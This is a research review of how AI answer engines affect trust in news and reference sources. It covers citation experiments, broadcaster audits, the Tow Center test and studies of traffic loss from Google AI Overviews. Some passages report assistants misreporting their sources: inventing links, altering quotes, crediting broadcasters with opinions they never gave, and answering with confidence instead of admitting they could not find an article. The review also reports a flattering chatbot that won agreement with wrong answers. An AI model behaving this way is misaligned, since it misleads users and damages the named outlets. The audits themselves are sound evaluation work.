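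Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Participants chose when to check, so this result does not establish that checking lowers trust, although the researchers' summary can be read that way. Someone who finds an answer odd has more reason to look at its source, so the doubt may have come first. Ding and colleagues' own theory implies this order, as it draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them.

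The people who checked also differed from those who didn't. Men, liberals and city dwellers checked more often, and a generally wary person may both check more and give lower ratings. To isolate the effect of checking, researchers would have to choose at random which participants see the source page. Ding and colleagues found that people who looked at a random citation did not give significantly lower ratings to the answers that followed, which hints that the effect would be small.

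Hovering over a citation is also a crude sign of checking it, because a mouse can cross the citation number by accident. Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% hovered over at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of that difference may come from having five citations to hover over rather than one.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, measured more directly whether people check a chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three and wrong about three. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot answered Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. Participants could also use a web search button or any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they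 visited.

Participants accepted wrong answers even though they could easily check them and earned a small reward for accuracy. Some checked every time and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the answer itself. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. They had good reason to suspect these participants of not trying, but a few may simply have trusted the chatbot, so the true rate of uncritical acceptance may be higher than the experiment suggests.

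The chatbot's answers included working links, but these accounted for only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants visited, so people who wanted to check an answer mostly went elsewhere. This is another reason to think that citations reassure readers more than they inform them. A publisher whose link appears in an answer may therefore get few visits, even from sceptical users.

People answered correctly more often when they consulted a second AI system, but not when they visited ordinary websites. The result for websites probably does not extend to everyday searches, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web pages conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A search was therefore quite likely to lead people back to the same mistake.

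Half the participants used a friendly version of the chatbot that added emojis and praised the question, and they were more likely than the rest to agree with it when it was wrong. Like the invented approval figures, the friendly tone made answers more convincing even though it was unrelated to the evidence.

People say they check sources more often than these experiments suggest. In six countries, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Ding and colleagues' participants hovered over a citation in only about one answer in ten, even though hovering takes less effort than clicking. However, those participants had little at stake, and neither experiment tested people who had a personal reason to get the answer right. The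 Reuters Institute also found that many people check AI answers on health and politics against traditional sources.

### Trust in the cited brand

Publishers have an interest in whether their names make AI answers more credible. The Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, examined this with an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK, which Reeves (2026) reports on its behalf in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*. More than 90% of people trusted an answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

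Reeves uses these figures to argue that AI companies depend on publishers, would have worse products without them and should support them financially. The association's members would benefit if AI companies and regulators accepted that argument. That interest is a reason to be careful with the claim that publishers' names raise trust in the answers that cite them, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

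In the survey, people who trusted a source more also tended to trust the answer citing it more, and there are several possible reasons. Some people trust most things they read and would rate both highly. Others may judge a source reliable because they agree with the answer that cites it. People also like to appear consistent, so they might be reluctant to tell a pollster that they trust an answer but completely distrust its source.

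An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the same answer with a well-known broadcaster's name, an unfamiliar site's name or no name. The studies by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues compared answers with and without references, but did not vary which outlet the references named. The effect of a particular name, which is what matters most to publishers, therefore remains largely untested.

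The AOP survey may also exaggerate how much the source matters in ordinary use, because asking people about a source makes them think about it. Someone reading an answer on a phone may never notice which sites it cites. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 50% of those who came across AI search answers said they trusted them, twice the AOP figure for answers with a neutral source. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

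Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, adds that trust in a source can hurt the publisher. About a third of people who completely trusted a source would stop after reading the AI answer, and so would about a third of those who completely distrusted it. The publishers' notice for the series, AOP's *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026), presents this as a paradox in which more trust leads to fewer clicks.

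In the survey, almost half of those who trusted a source completely or somewhat said they would click on at least one link, while hardly anyone said they would click on sources they completely distrusted. Trusted names therefore seem to attract more clicks overall, even if some readers are satisfied with the answer and go no further. The type of engine also matters: 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on a media link, compared with 37% of people using AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. These figures are stated intentions, and people may click less often than they expect.

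### The engine as a judge of news

An answer engine can also affect trust by judging the news itself. In the 2026 Digital News Report, a third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot to assess a source.

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines each, from 0 to 10, on how accurate and how worth sharing they were. One group saw no assessment of the headlines. A second saw ChatGPT's assessment, ranging from accurate to inaccurate. A third saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news coverage by political leaning, and a fourth saw the same labels with left and right swapped. The headlines also carried randomly chosen numbers of likes, shares and comments.

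Despite the paper's title, the GroundNews labels raised average accuracy ratings the most. ChatGPT's verdicts raised them almost as much and had the largest effect on willingness to share. Likes and shares made no clear difference to perceived accuracy. Hoq and colleagues suggest that like and share counts may matter little outside a real social network, where people can see who else approved.

These averages can't show whether people defer more to ChatGPT or to GroundNews. ChatGPT's average effect depends on how many headlines it called accurate. If it had rejected all 21, a very persuasive ChatGPT would have lowered the average instead of raising it. A better measure of influence is how much people's ratings change when the verdict on the same headline changes. Hoq and colleagues swapped the GroundNews labels but had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdicts reversed.

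Hoq and colleagues found that people gave much higher ratings to headlines that ChatGPT had called accurate than to those it had called inaccurate. Part of this difference would probably exist without ChatGPT, since the headlines it rejects may already look doubtful to readers. Comparing each headline's ratings with those from the group that saw no assessment would show how much ChatGPT's verdict changed them. The researchers mention further analyses in which the verdicts moved ratings in both directions, which suggests that the verdicts had some effect.

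Participants rated headlines with GroundNews labels as more accurate than headlines with no label, even when the labels had been swapped. They may have taken any label, whatever it said, as a sign that someone had examined the headline. Li and Aral's participants seem to have treated references similarly.

ChatGPT's clearest advantage was that it had a fairly similar effect on conservatives, moderates and liberals, whereas conservatives gave less weight to GroundNews than the other two groups did. Politics still had some influence, because "accurate" verdicts did more for headlines that matched a participant's own leaning. An answer engine whose verdicts both sides accept could shift trust between outlets more easily than a fact-checker that one side dismisses. Whether that shift did any good would depend on how sound the engine's verdicts were.

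An AI summary can change what people think even if they haven't asked for a judgement. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, others had one that stressed harms, and the rest had none. People's attitudes moved in the direction the summary stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely responses vary. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes slightly more than one in the middle.

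Summaries that stressed harms also changed people's intentions and their support for related policies, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. In several comparisons, people who generally trusted AI more were easier to persuade. A summary about a newspaper's reliability might sway readers similarly, but Xu and colleagues studied health topics, and opinions about a familiar newspaper may be harder to change.

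### Trust in the answer and trust in its source

Most of these studies measured trust in an answer, a headline or a claim, and none tracked whether a particular answer changed people's trust in the source it cited. Li and Aral asked about the response because they thought people pay less attention to sources in AI search. That is a reasonable way to study whether people believe answers, but a rise of 0.09 points could reflect trust in the engine, trust in the cited sites or a vague impression of thoroughness. The AOP survey measured trust in the source, but used it to explain trust in the answer and did not test whether the answer changed people's opinion of the source.

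An experiment on that effect would ask people to rate their trust in a broadcaster before and after reading an answer that cites it. Some participants would get an accurate answer and others one with a mistake that the broadcaster never made. If the second group's trust fell further, readers would be blaming the broadcaster for the engine's error. Participants would have to notice the mistake or learn about it later for it to affect their trust. The experiment would also need to run long enough to show whether a single bad answer has a lasting effect or whether any damage builds up over many.

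Research by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found at least one significant error in 45% of AI assistants' responses about the news, so readers could often blame the wrong party for a mistake. Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, a survey of UK adults, asked whom people hold responsible for errors in AI news summaries and how those errors affect their trust in the media.

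## False news attributed to broadcasters: from Apple's alerts to the 2025 audit

In December 2024 an AI-generated news alert from Apple made it look as though BBC News had reported that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, who had been arrested over the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. Apple suspended its AI-generated news alerts the following month, as Owen (2025) reports for Nieman Lab.

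The Apple incident shows the problem in its simplest form, although Apple's software wasn't an answer engine, since nobody had asked it a question. The alert seemed to come from the BBC, so a reader who later learned the story was false had little reason to blame Apple. People who ask ChatGPT or Gemini about the news know that a machine wrote the reply, and they could blame either the machine or the outlet it names. Several audits since then have measured how often assistants misreport the news, but they provide much less evidence about whom readers blame.

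### The BBC's audit of February 2025

The BBC asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. It changed its website's settings so that their crawlers could read those articles. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then graded 362 answers. Owen reports that they found significant issues in 51% of the answers and factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates, in 19%.

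Some of the errors could have affected what people did. Gemini said that the NHS, Britain's health service, recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping, but the NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit. Other errors concerned recent events, such as when ChatGPT described Ismail Haniyeh as part of the Hamas leadership five months after his assassination.

The BBC also checked the quotes that the assistants attributed to its articles and found that 13% differed from the original wording or did not appear in the cited article. An altered quote is a particular problem for a news outlet because readers expect words inside quotation marks to be exact and assume that the named outlet checked them.

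### Twenty-two broadcasters grade the answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, joined the BBC in a much larger audit. The EBU published the results in October 2025 in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They included Germany's ARD and ZDF, Ukraine's Suspilne, and NPR in the United States.

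Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions. They based the questions on real searches, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to trick the assistants. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test.

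The audit produced 2,709 graded answers to these questions. Another 353 answers, to optional questions on local and national news, supplied examples but did not count towards the main percentages. In all, 271 journalists did the grading without knowing which assistant had written which answer. They assessed five things:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts were right and any direct quotes matched the cited source.
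- **Sourcing:** whether the sources supported the claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether the answer made clear which statements were opinions and whose they were.
- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant had added a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster.
- **Context:** whether a reader with no special knowledge would get a complete and fair picture.

For each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues, or said that they didn't know. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing problems were significant in 31% of answers, and accuracy problems in 20%.

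The table compares the assistants. The accuracy column, which comes from the published counts, covers facts only, so it is lower than the 20% figure, which also includes faulty quotes. The quotes column covers only answers that contained a direct quote.

| Share with a significant issue | Any | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
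| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result because of its sourcing, although it had the fewest significant factual errors. The audit automatically counted an answer as having a significant sourcing issue if it had no link to a specific page, and 42% of Gemini's answers had none. A correct answer could therefore still count towards the 45% of answers with a significant issue. Without Gemini, that figure would have been about 34%.

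Assistants had the most trouble with stories that had changed quickly or involved disputed claims. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. Several assistants still named Francis as pope in late May 2025, after Leo XIV had succeeded him, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of Francis's death.

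### An answer about the Los Angeles fires

One of Gemini's answers shows how an assistant can misrepresent an outlet without getting the underlying facts wrong. On 3 June 2025 CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started and told it to use CBC News sources where possible. Gemini replied that investigators had not identified what ignited every fire, and that CBC News reports highlighted the role of climate change in making the fires more likely and more severe. It introduced a list of causes with "according to CBC News" and ended by saying that CBC News emphasised human-caused climate change as the underlying condition.

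None of the five links led to CBC. The one beside the claim about CBC's reports led to NPR, and the others led to World Weather Attribution (a group that studies how climate change influences extreme weather), a website about wildfires, Britannica and the American broadcaster PBS. CBC's journalists searched their own coverage for the statements and found nothing similar except in interviews with experts.

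The claim about climate change may well be right, since World Weather Attribution found that climate change had made such a disaster more likely. But Gemini presented this finding as the position of CBC, a broadcaster that is supposed to be impartial, and a fact-checker who looked only at the science might have missed that error. Someone who disputes the finding would have a reason to think that CBC takes sides.

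The wording of the test probably encouraged this mistake. The EBU suggests that Gemini mentioned CBC because it was asked for CBC sources, without finding anything from CBC. A user who asked about the fires without requesting CBC sources might never have seen CBC's name. Journalists noted incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims of this sort in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

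Other assistants also turned sources' opinions into broadcasters' opinions. Asked about the same fires, Copilot credited ZDF with an analysis that had come from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. In an answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" thought Viktor Orbán had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions, although SVT had only reported such criticism.

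Some errors harmed broadcasters in less obvious ways:

- Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.
- Gemini answered the same question for Radio France with material from a satirical programme and did not mention that it was satire.
- Three assistants invented links for Norway's NRK. NRK worried that dead links to its own site would make readers think it had removed articles on sensitive subjects without explanation.

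Of the 2,709 answers, 2,221 referred to the broadcaster's content, and 15% of those misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy or faulty quote. That is about 12% of all answers. This figure is more relevant to trust in the named outlet than 45%, which includes missing links and thin context. The rate in everyday use is probably lower than 12%, because most people don't ask an assistant to use a particular broadcaster.

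### How much the 45% depends on the graders

The broadcasters were judging products they regard as a threat. Some had legal disputes with AI companies, and the group wanted the results to change policy. The EBU's press release for the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), says members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. DW, a German broadcaster that took part, reports that the EBU also joined the campaign "Facts In: Facts Out", which asks AI companies to take more responsibility for how they handle news.

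This interest doesn't make the grades wrong. A broadcaster's own journalists are the people best able to tell whether it said something, and hiding the assistants' names kept them from favouring one company over another. Project teams also reviewed every issue marked as significant to check that the evidence supported it. That review was more likely to catch false alarms than errors the journalists had missed, so it probably lowered the final figure.

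The bigger weakness is that "significant" is a judgement. The journalists who graded the answers had definitions, examples and training videos, but the audit did not report how often two of them would independently give the same answer the same grade. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, but if their results had differed only by chance, nearly all of the broadcasters would probably have fallen between 36% and 54%. The assistants may have worked better in some languages than others, or some broadcasters may have graded more strictly. The EBU says it did not design the audit to separate these explanations.

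Some of the findings depend much less on judgement, because anyone can check whether an answer contains a link, whether the link works and whether a quotation matches the page. The figures for Gemini answers with no direct source (42%) and, for the most part, for answers containing quotes that had faulty ones (12%) are therefore more reliable than those for context or editorialisation.

The audit also did not compare the assistants with people. Journalists might have found significant issues in short answers that other journalists had written to the same 30 questions, or in the first article that a search engine returned. The standard seems to have been strict, since 81% of answers had at least a minor issue. The EBU accepts that news organisations make similar errors, but argues that they have procedures for admitting and correcting them. That is a fair point about accountability, but it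 does not show how much less accurate the assistants were than people.

Finally, the audit left out Google's AI Overviews, because Google didn't show them for most of the 30 questions.

### The Tow Center's test of source identification

In March 2025, between the two broadcasters' audits, Columbia University's Tow Center published a higher error rate. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools, including the four that the broadcasters audited. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

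This was a much narrower task than answering a question about the news. An assistant can find out who the pope is from dozens of reliable pages, but an excerpt has only one original source. The researchers counted a response as fully correct only if it gave the right article, publisher and web address. They had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

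The tools also had less access than in the broadcasters' audits. Many of the publishers blocked some of the crawlers, and the Tow Center left those blocks in place to see whether the tools would indicate when they couldn't find an article. Most rarely did. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more queries than it answered.

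People seldom paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask where it came from, and the Tow Center acknowledges that its design may not reflect normal use. It also ran each query only once, although the same prompt can produce different answers. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants give people false news. It is better evidence that, in early 2025, these tools could not reliably identify which newsroom had produced a piece of reporting. DeepSeek, for example, named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts.

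Licensing agreements that gave AI companies access to publishers' articles did not reliably help the tools identify those articles. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a partnership with OpenAI. However, Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

The Tow Center asked all the companies for comment, and two replied. OpenAI said that it helped users discover publishers' work through summaries, quotes and clear links, and that it had worked with partners to improve citation accuracy. Microsoft said that it respected publishers' instructions to crawlers. Neither addressed the specific findings.

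### Newer models and different tests in 2026

The assistants had already improved between the BBC's two rounds of testing. Among BBC-graded answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which makes the improvement look smaller than it was. But the organisers of the second round had to choose their questions further ahead, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which probably made the test easier.

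The improvement was uneven. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, but the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an event in July 2026, still cites the October 2025 figures, which suggests no new round had been published by then. Researchers elsewhere have tested newer models, but with different methods.

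Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News articles in six languages, producing 2,100 in total. Each question asked for a detail, such as a figure or a location, and offered five options. The chatbots answered 88% correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, compared with 85.0% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for the older GPT-4o mini.

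These scores overstate the chatbots' accuracy because the multiple-choice options helped them. In a check on one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Chatbots without web search still got 51% to 61% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

Real questions also contain mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues rewrote some of the American questions to include a small falsehood, such as a wrong attribution. The four leading chatbots in this test scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions, but on the altered ones they scored from 70% (Grok 4) down to 19% (GPT-5). Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and at least 89% in each of the other languages.

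More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or found an article on the same subject with different details. When it found the right article, it usually answered correctly. This fits a July 2026 study that involved no search. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the features that three web browsers use to summarise whatever article is open. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets and used a language model to compare each sentence with the original article. The model agreed with human graders on 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

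On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted, often accurate background information. Xia and colleagues say their result revises the pessimistic picture from the earlier audits.

Much of the contrast comes from counting sentences instead of whole answers, since a low error rate per sentence can still mean a fairly high one per answer. The summaries in the human-checked sample had about ten sentences each. If that is typical and the contradictions were spread evenly, a little over a fifth of the summaries would contain at least one, which is close to the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem in the broadcasters' audit. The two figures aren't equivalent, because many of the contradictions were trivial, such as a plural in place of a singular, and errors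 may cluster in the worst summaries.

The two tasks also carry different risks for an outlet. A browser summary has only one source, which the reader has already opened, so it cannot credit the wrong newsroom. An assistant that combines several articles can attach one outlet's name to another's claim. The results for browser summaries are reassuring about how well newer systems condense a news story, but they do not show that assistants have stopped misattributing claims.

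The failure rate in a study by Forum AI depended heavily on what counted as a failure. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error. The failure rate rose to 90% when the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

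### Whom readers blame

The broadcasters and the Tow Center both say these errors damage trust in news organisations. In the EBU's press release, its deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, argues that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The Tow Center says chatbots' mistakes harm the reputations of the publishers they cite. Both claims are plausible, but the audits graded only what assistants wrote, so they cannot show whether anyone came to trust the BBC or CBC less.

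Related research shows trust passing in the other direction, from the outlet to the assistant. CJR, an American journalism magazine, describes a study by Hagar and colleagues in which participants scanned an answer's citations for names like CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. Some called this a "transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the AI. This doesn't mean readers will blame the outlet for the assistant's mistakes. Someone who already trusts CNN and finds a mistake may well conclude that the AI misread CNN. A reader with no firm opinion of the outlet has less reason to assume the mistake was the AI's.

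*Full Disclosure, Less Trust*, a 2026 paper on how newsrooms disclose their use of AI, reviews experiments in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true. In another experiment, readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy although they judged them accurate and fair. These experiments concern AI that a news outlet appears to use itself. The results may not apply when an outside company's assistant garbles a story, because the outlet did not choose to use AI. In that case, a visible AI label might even protect the outlet by giving readers someone else to blame.

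None of these studies measured trust in a named outlet before and after an outside summariser made a mistake. The argument that such mistakes damage an outlet's reputation therefore depends on several conditions that researchers have studied only separately, if at all.

A false answer can affect trust in an outlet only if readers see the outlet's name. The broadcasters' prompts made that likely, but it may be much less common in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its responses, the two Gemini models in 4.1% and 6.9%, and the other three almost never, even though every question came from a BBC article. Suzgun and colleagues think the low rates partly reflect the BBC's restrictions on crawlers.

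Readers must also notice the error. Journalists in the broadcasters' audit said checking a single answer could take hours, so most mistakes probably go unnoticed. Apple's false alert was unusual because it concerned a prominent criminal case, so many people were likely to learn the truth soon.

A misattributed opinion can change what people think of an outlet even if they never discover the mistake. Someone who reads and believes that SVT is among Orbán's critics may decide that SVT is biased. A supporter of Orbán would probably then trust SVT less, while an opponent might trust it more. For a broadcaster whose reputation depends on impartiality, this may be a greater risk than a wrong date. The EBU found significant editorialising that readers might attribute to the broadcaster in 141 answers, or 6% of those that referred to the broadcaster's content.

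Misrepresentation can also improve an outlet's image. Xia and colleagues found that about a third of articles that favoured or opposed a political party got neutral summaries, and that 87% of articles with clickbait or sensationalism got summaries without any. A reader who sees only the summaries may think a partisan site is more restrained than it is. Xia and colleagues did not test readers' reactions, and they call the effect on trust in journalism an open question. If AI summaries do affect trust, some of the least careful outlets could gain it, while impartial broadcasters could lose it because the summaries attribute invented opinions to them.

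## Google's AI Overviews and visits to Wikipedia and news sites

Even an accurate AI answer can reduce visits to its source, which can then lose recognition, money and volunteers. If the source's work gets worse as a result, the source deserves less trust.

Researchers have good evidence for the first step, the loss of visits, but less for the later ones. The 2017 British tracking study measured whether people could name an outlet, but only after they had opened one of its stories. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan did not estimate whether fewer visits led to fewer edits, though they cite research suggesting that a larger audience gives Wikipedia's contributors more incentive to write.

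The closest evidence on contributors comes from studies of chatbots rather than AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites a study in which questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. Another study, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did. It found weaker evidence that people edited them less. None of these results shows whether readers came to trust the sites less.

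### The same articles in three languages

Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States on 15 May 2024, but in the European Union only in early 2025. Wikipedia covers many subjects in several languages, and the Wikimedia Foundation publishes monthly counts of how many people reach each article from a search engine. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could therefore compare search visits to an English article with those to the German or French article on the same subject, before and after the American launch.

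Visits to the German and French articles indicate what would probably have happened to visits to the English ones without AI Overviews. If interest in a subject fades everywhere, visits should fall in all three languages, so an extra fall in English suggests a cause that mainly affected English readers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The study runs from December 2023 to December 2024 and covers 499,927 pairs of English and German articles and 530,873 pairs of English and French articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan kept only articles with at least ten search visits in both languages in every month before the launch, to avoid unreliable small counts. The table gives the average number of search visits per article per month.

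| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, paired with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, paired with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Visits fell in every language, so most of the English decline probably had causes other than AI Overviews. In the German comparison, search visits fell to 84.3% of their earlier level for English articles and 89.2% for German articles. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 94.5%, so English visits were about 5.5% lower than if they had fallen at the German rate. The published estimate is 5.45%. The same calculation for French gives 4.82%.

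Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reached these figures with a statistical model that can handle the English edition's much larger scale and counts of zero, and that gives popular articles more weight. Its margins of error suggest that the fall could be from about 3% to 8% in the German comparison and from 2% to 7% in the French one.

### From 5% to 100 million visits

To turn the percentages into visits, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan averaged the two estimates, which gives a fall of 5.14%. After the launch, the English articles received about 1.852 billion search visits a month, again averaging the two samples. That is 94.86% of the roughly 1.952 billion they would otherwise have received, so the loss is roughly 100 million visits a month. Taking 5.14% of 1.852 billion gives only 95 million, which is too low because the 1.852 billion already reflects the fall.

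The figure counts only visits that came straight from a search engine. Someone who arrives that way may go on to other Wikipedia articles, and clicks from one article to another make up about 40% of the site's traffic. The total loss could therefore be larger, but the published data do not include how many of those clicks began with a search.

The loss is still small compared with Wikipedia's total readership. Pew Research Center counts an average of 508 million page views a day over the past decade, about half of them in English. That is around 7.5 billion English views a month, so 100 million visits are a little over 1%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site with advertising would earn between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month from the same number of visits. Wikipedia has no advertising, but it could lose donations and editors.

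### How firm the 5% estimate is

The 5% fall in search visits to English Wikipedia is measured across all searches, many of which never produced an AI Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Google extended the feature to Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024 and announced a much wider expansion that October, so many readers elsewhere had no access for most of the study period. If American readers accounted for the entire fall, their search visits would have dropped by about 13%. Even where AI Overviews were available, Google showed them for only some searches, and the Wikimedia Foundation's records combine Google with other search engines.

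The Foundation's article-level data show which language edition people read but not where they were, so language has to serve as a proxy for country. This works fairly well for German, since about 90% of the German edition's traffic comes from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but less well for English, which people read all over the world. Including readers who had no AI Overviews probably makes the measured effect too small.

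Seasonal habits are a more serious problem because they could create a difference unrelated to AI. The study compares winter and early spring with the rest of the year, and its 13 months of data cannot show how the gap between English and German usually changes in summer. Long American school holidays, for instance, might reduce English visits more than German ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan checked for an earlier decline by pretending that the launch had happened in March, and found none, but that test doesn't include a summer month. English visits generally stayed below the German and French pattern until December, which is better evidence against a purely seasonal explanation.

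The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison language. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Japanese articles for comparison and ended the sample in July, before the feature reached Japan, they found a fall of 16.5%. English visits fell by about as much as in the other samples, but Japanese visits rose slightly. They treat this result only as support for the direction of the effect, because the Japanese audience is quite different and the period is short.

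In the French comparison, English visits had been rising relative to French ones before the launch. If that trend would have continued without AI Overviews, the loss of English visits was about 11%.

An earlier version of the study estimated a fall of about 15%, which Zhang and colleagues still cite, but the October 2026 estimate of about 5% replaces it. Together, the comparisons are convincing evidence that AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia, but the reduction could easily be several percentage points larger or smaller.

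### Wikipedia's 8% fall in 2025

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. That figure includes declines from any cause, while the 5% that people often compare it with is an estimate of how one Google feature affected search visits in 2024.

AI Overviews may have contributed to the 8% drop, since they appeared in many more countries in 2025. But American readers already had them for much of 2024, so comparing the two years misses part of their effect. Some people may also have asked a chatbot instead of searching, or turned to video and social media.

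The Foundation also has to separate human readers from bots, which is difficult when bots produce more than 88 billion views a year. If its filters miss many bots one year and catch them the next, human readership will seem to fall even if it hasn't.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*) decided at random who saw the summaries, which avoided the problem of comparing languages. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. A browser extension recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

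The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. For 374 others, it removed AI Overviews and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to Google's AI Mode. More than 95% of participants in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

Google generated an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, participants made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when they could see the overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it, so the overviews cut clicks by about 38%. With overviews visible, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when they were hidden. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

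In the June 2026 revision, clicks fell by 39.8% and searches without a click rose by 34.5%, according to PPC Land. The April draft gave 38% and 33%, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

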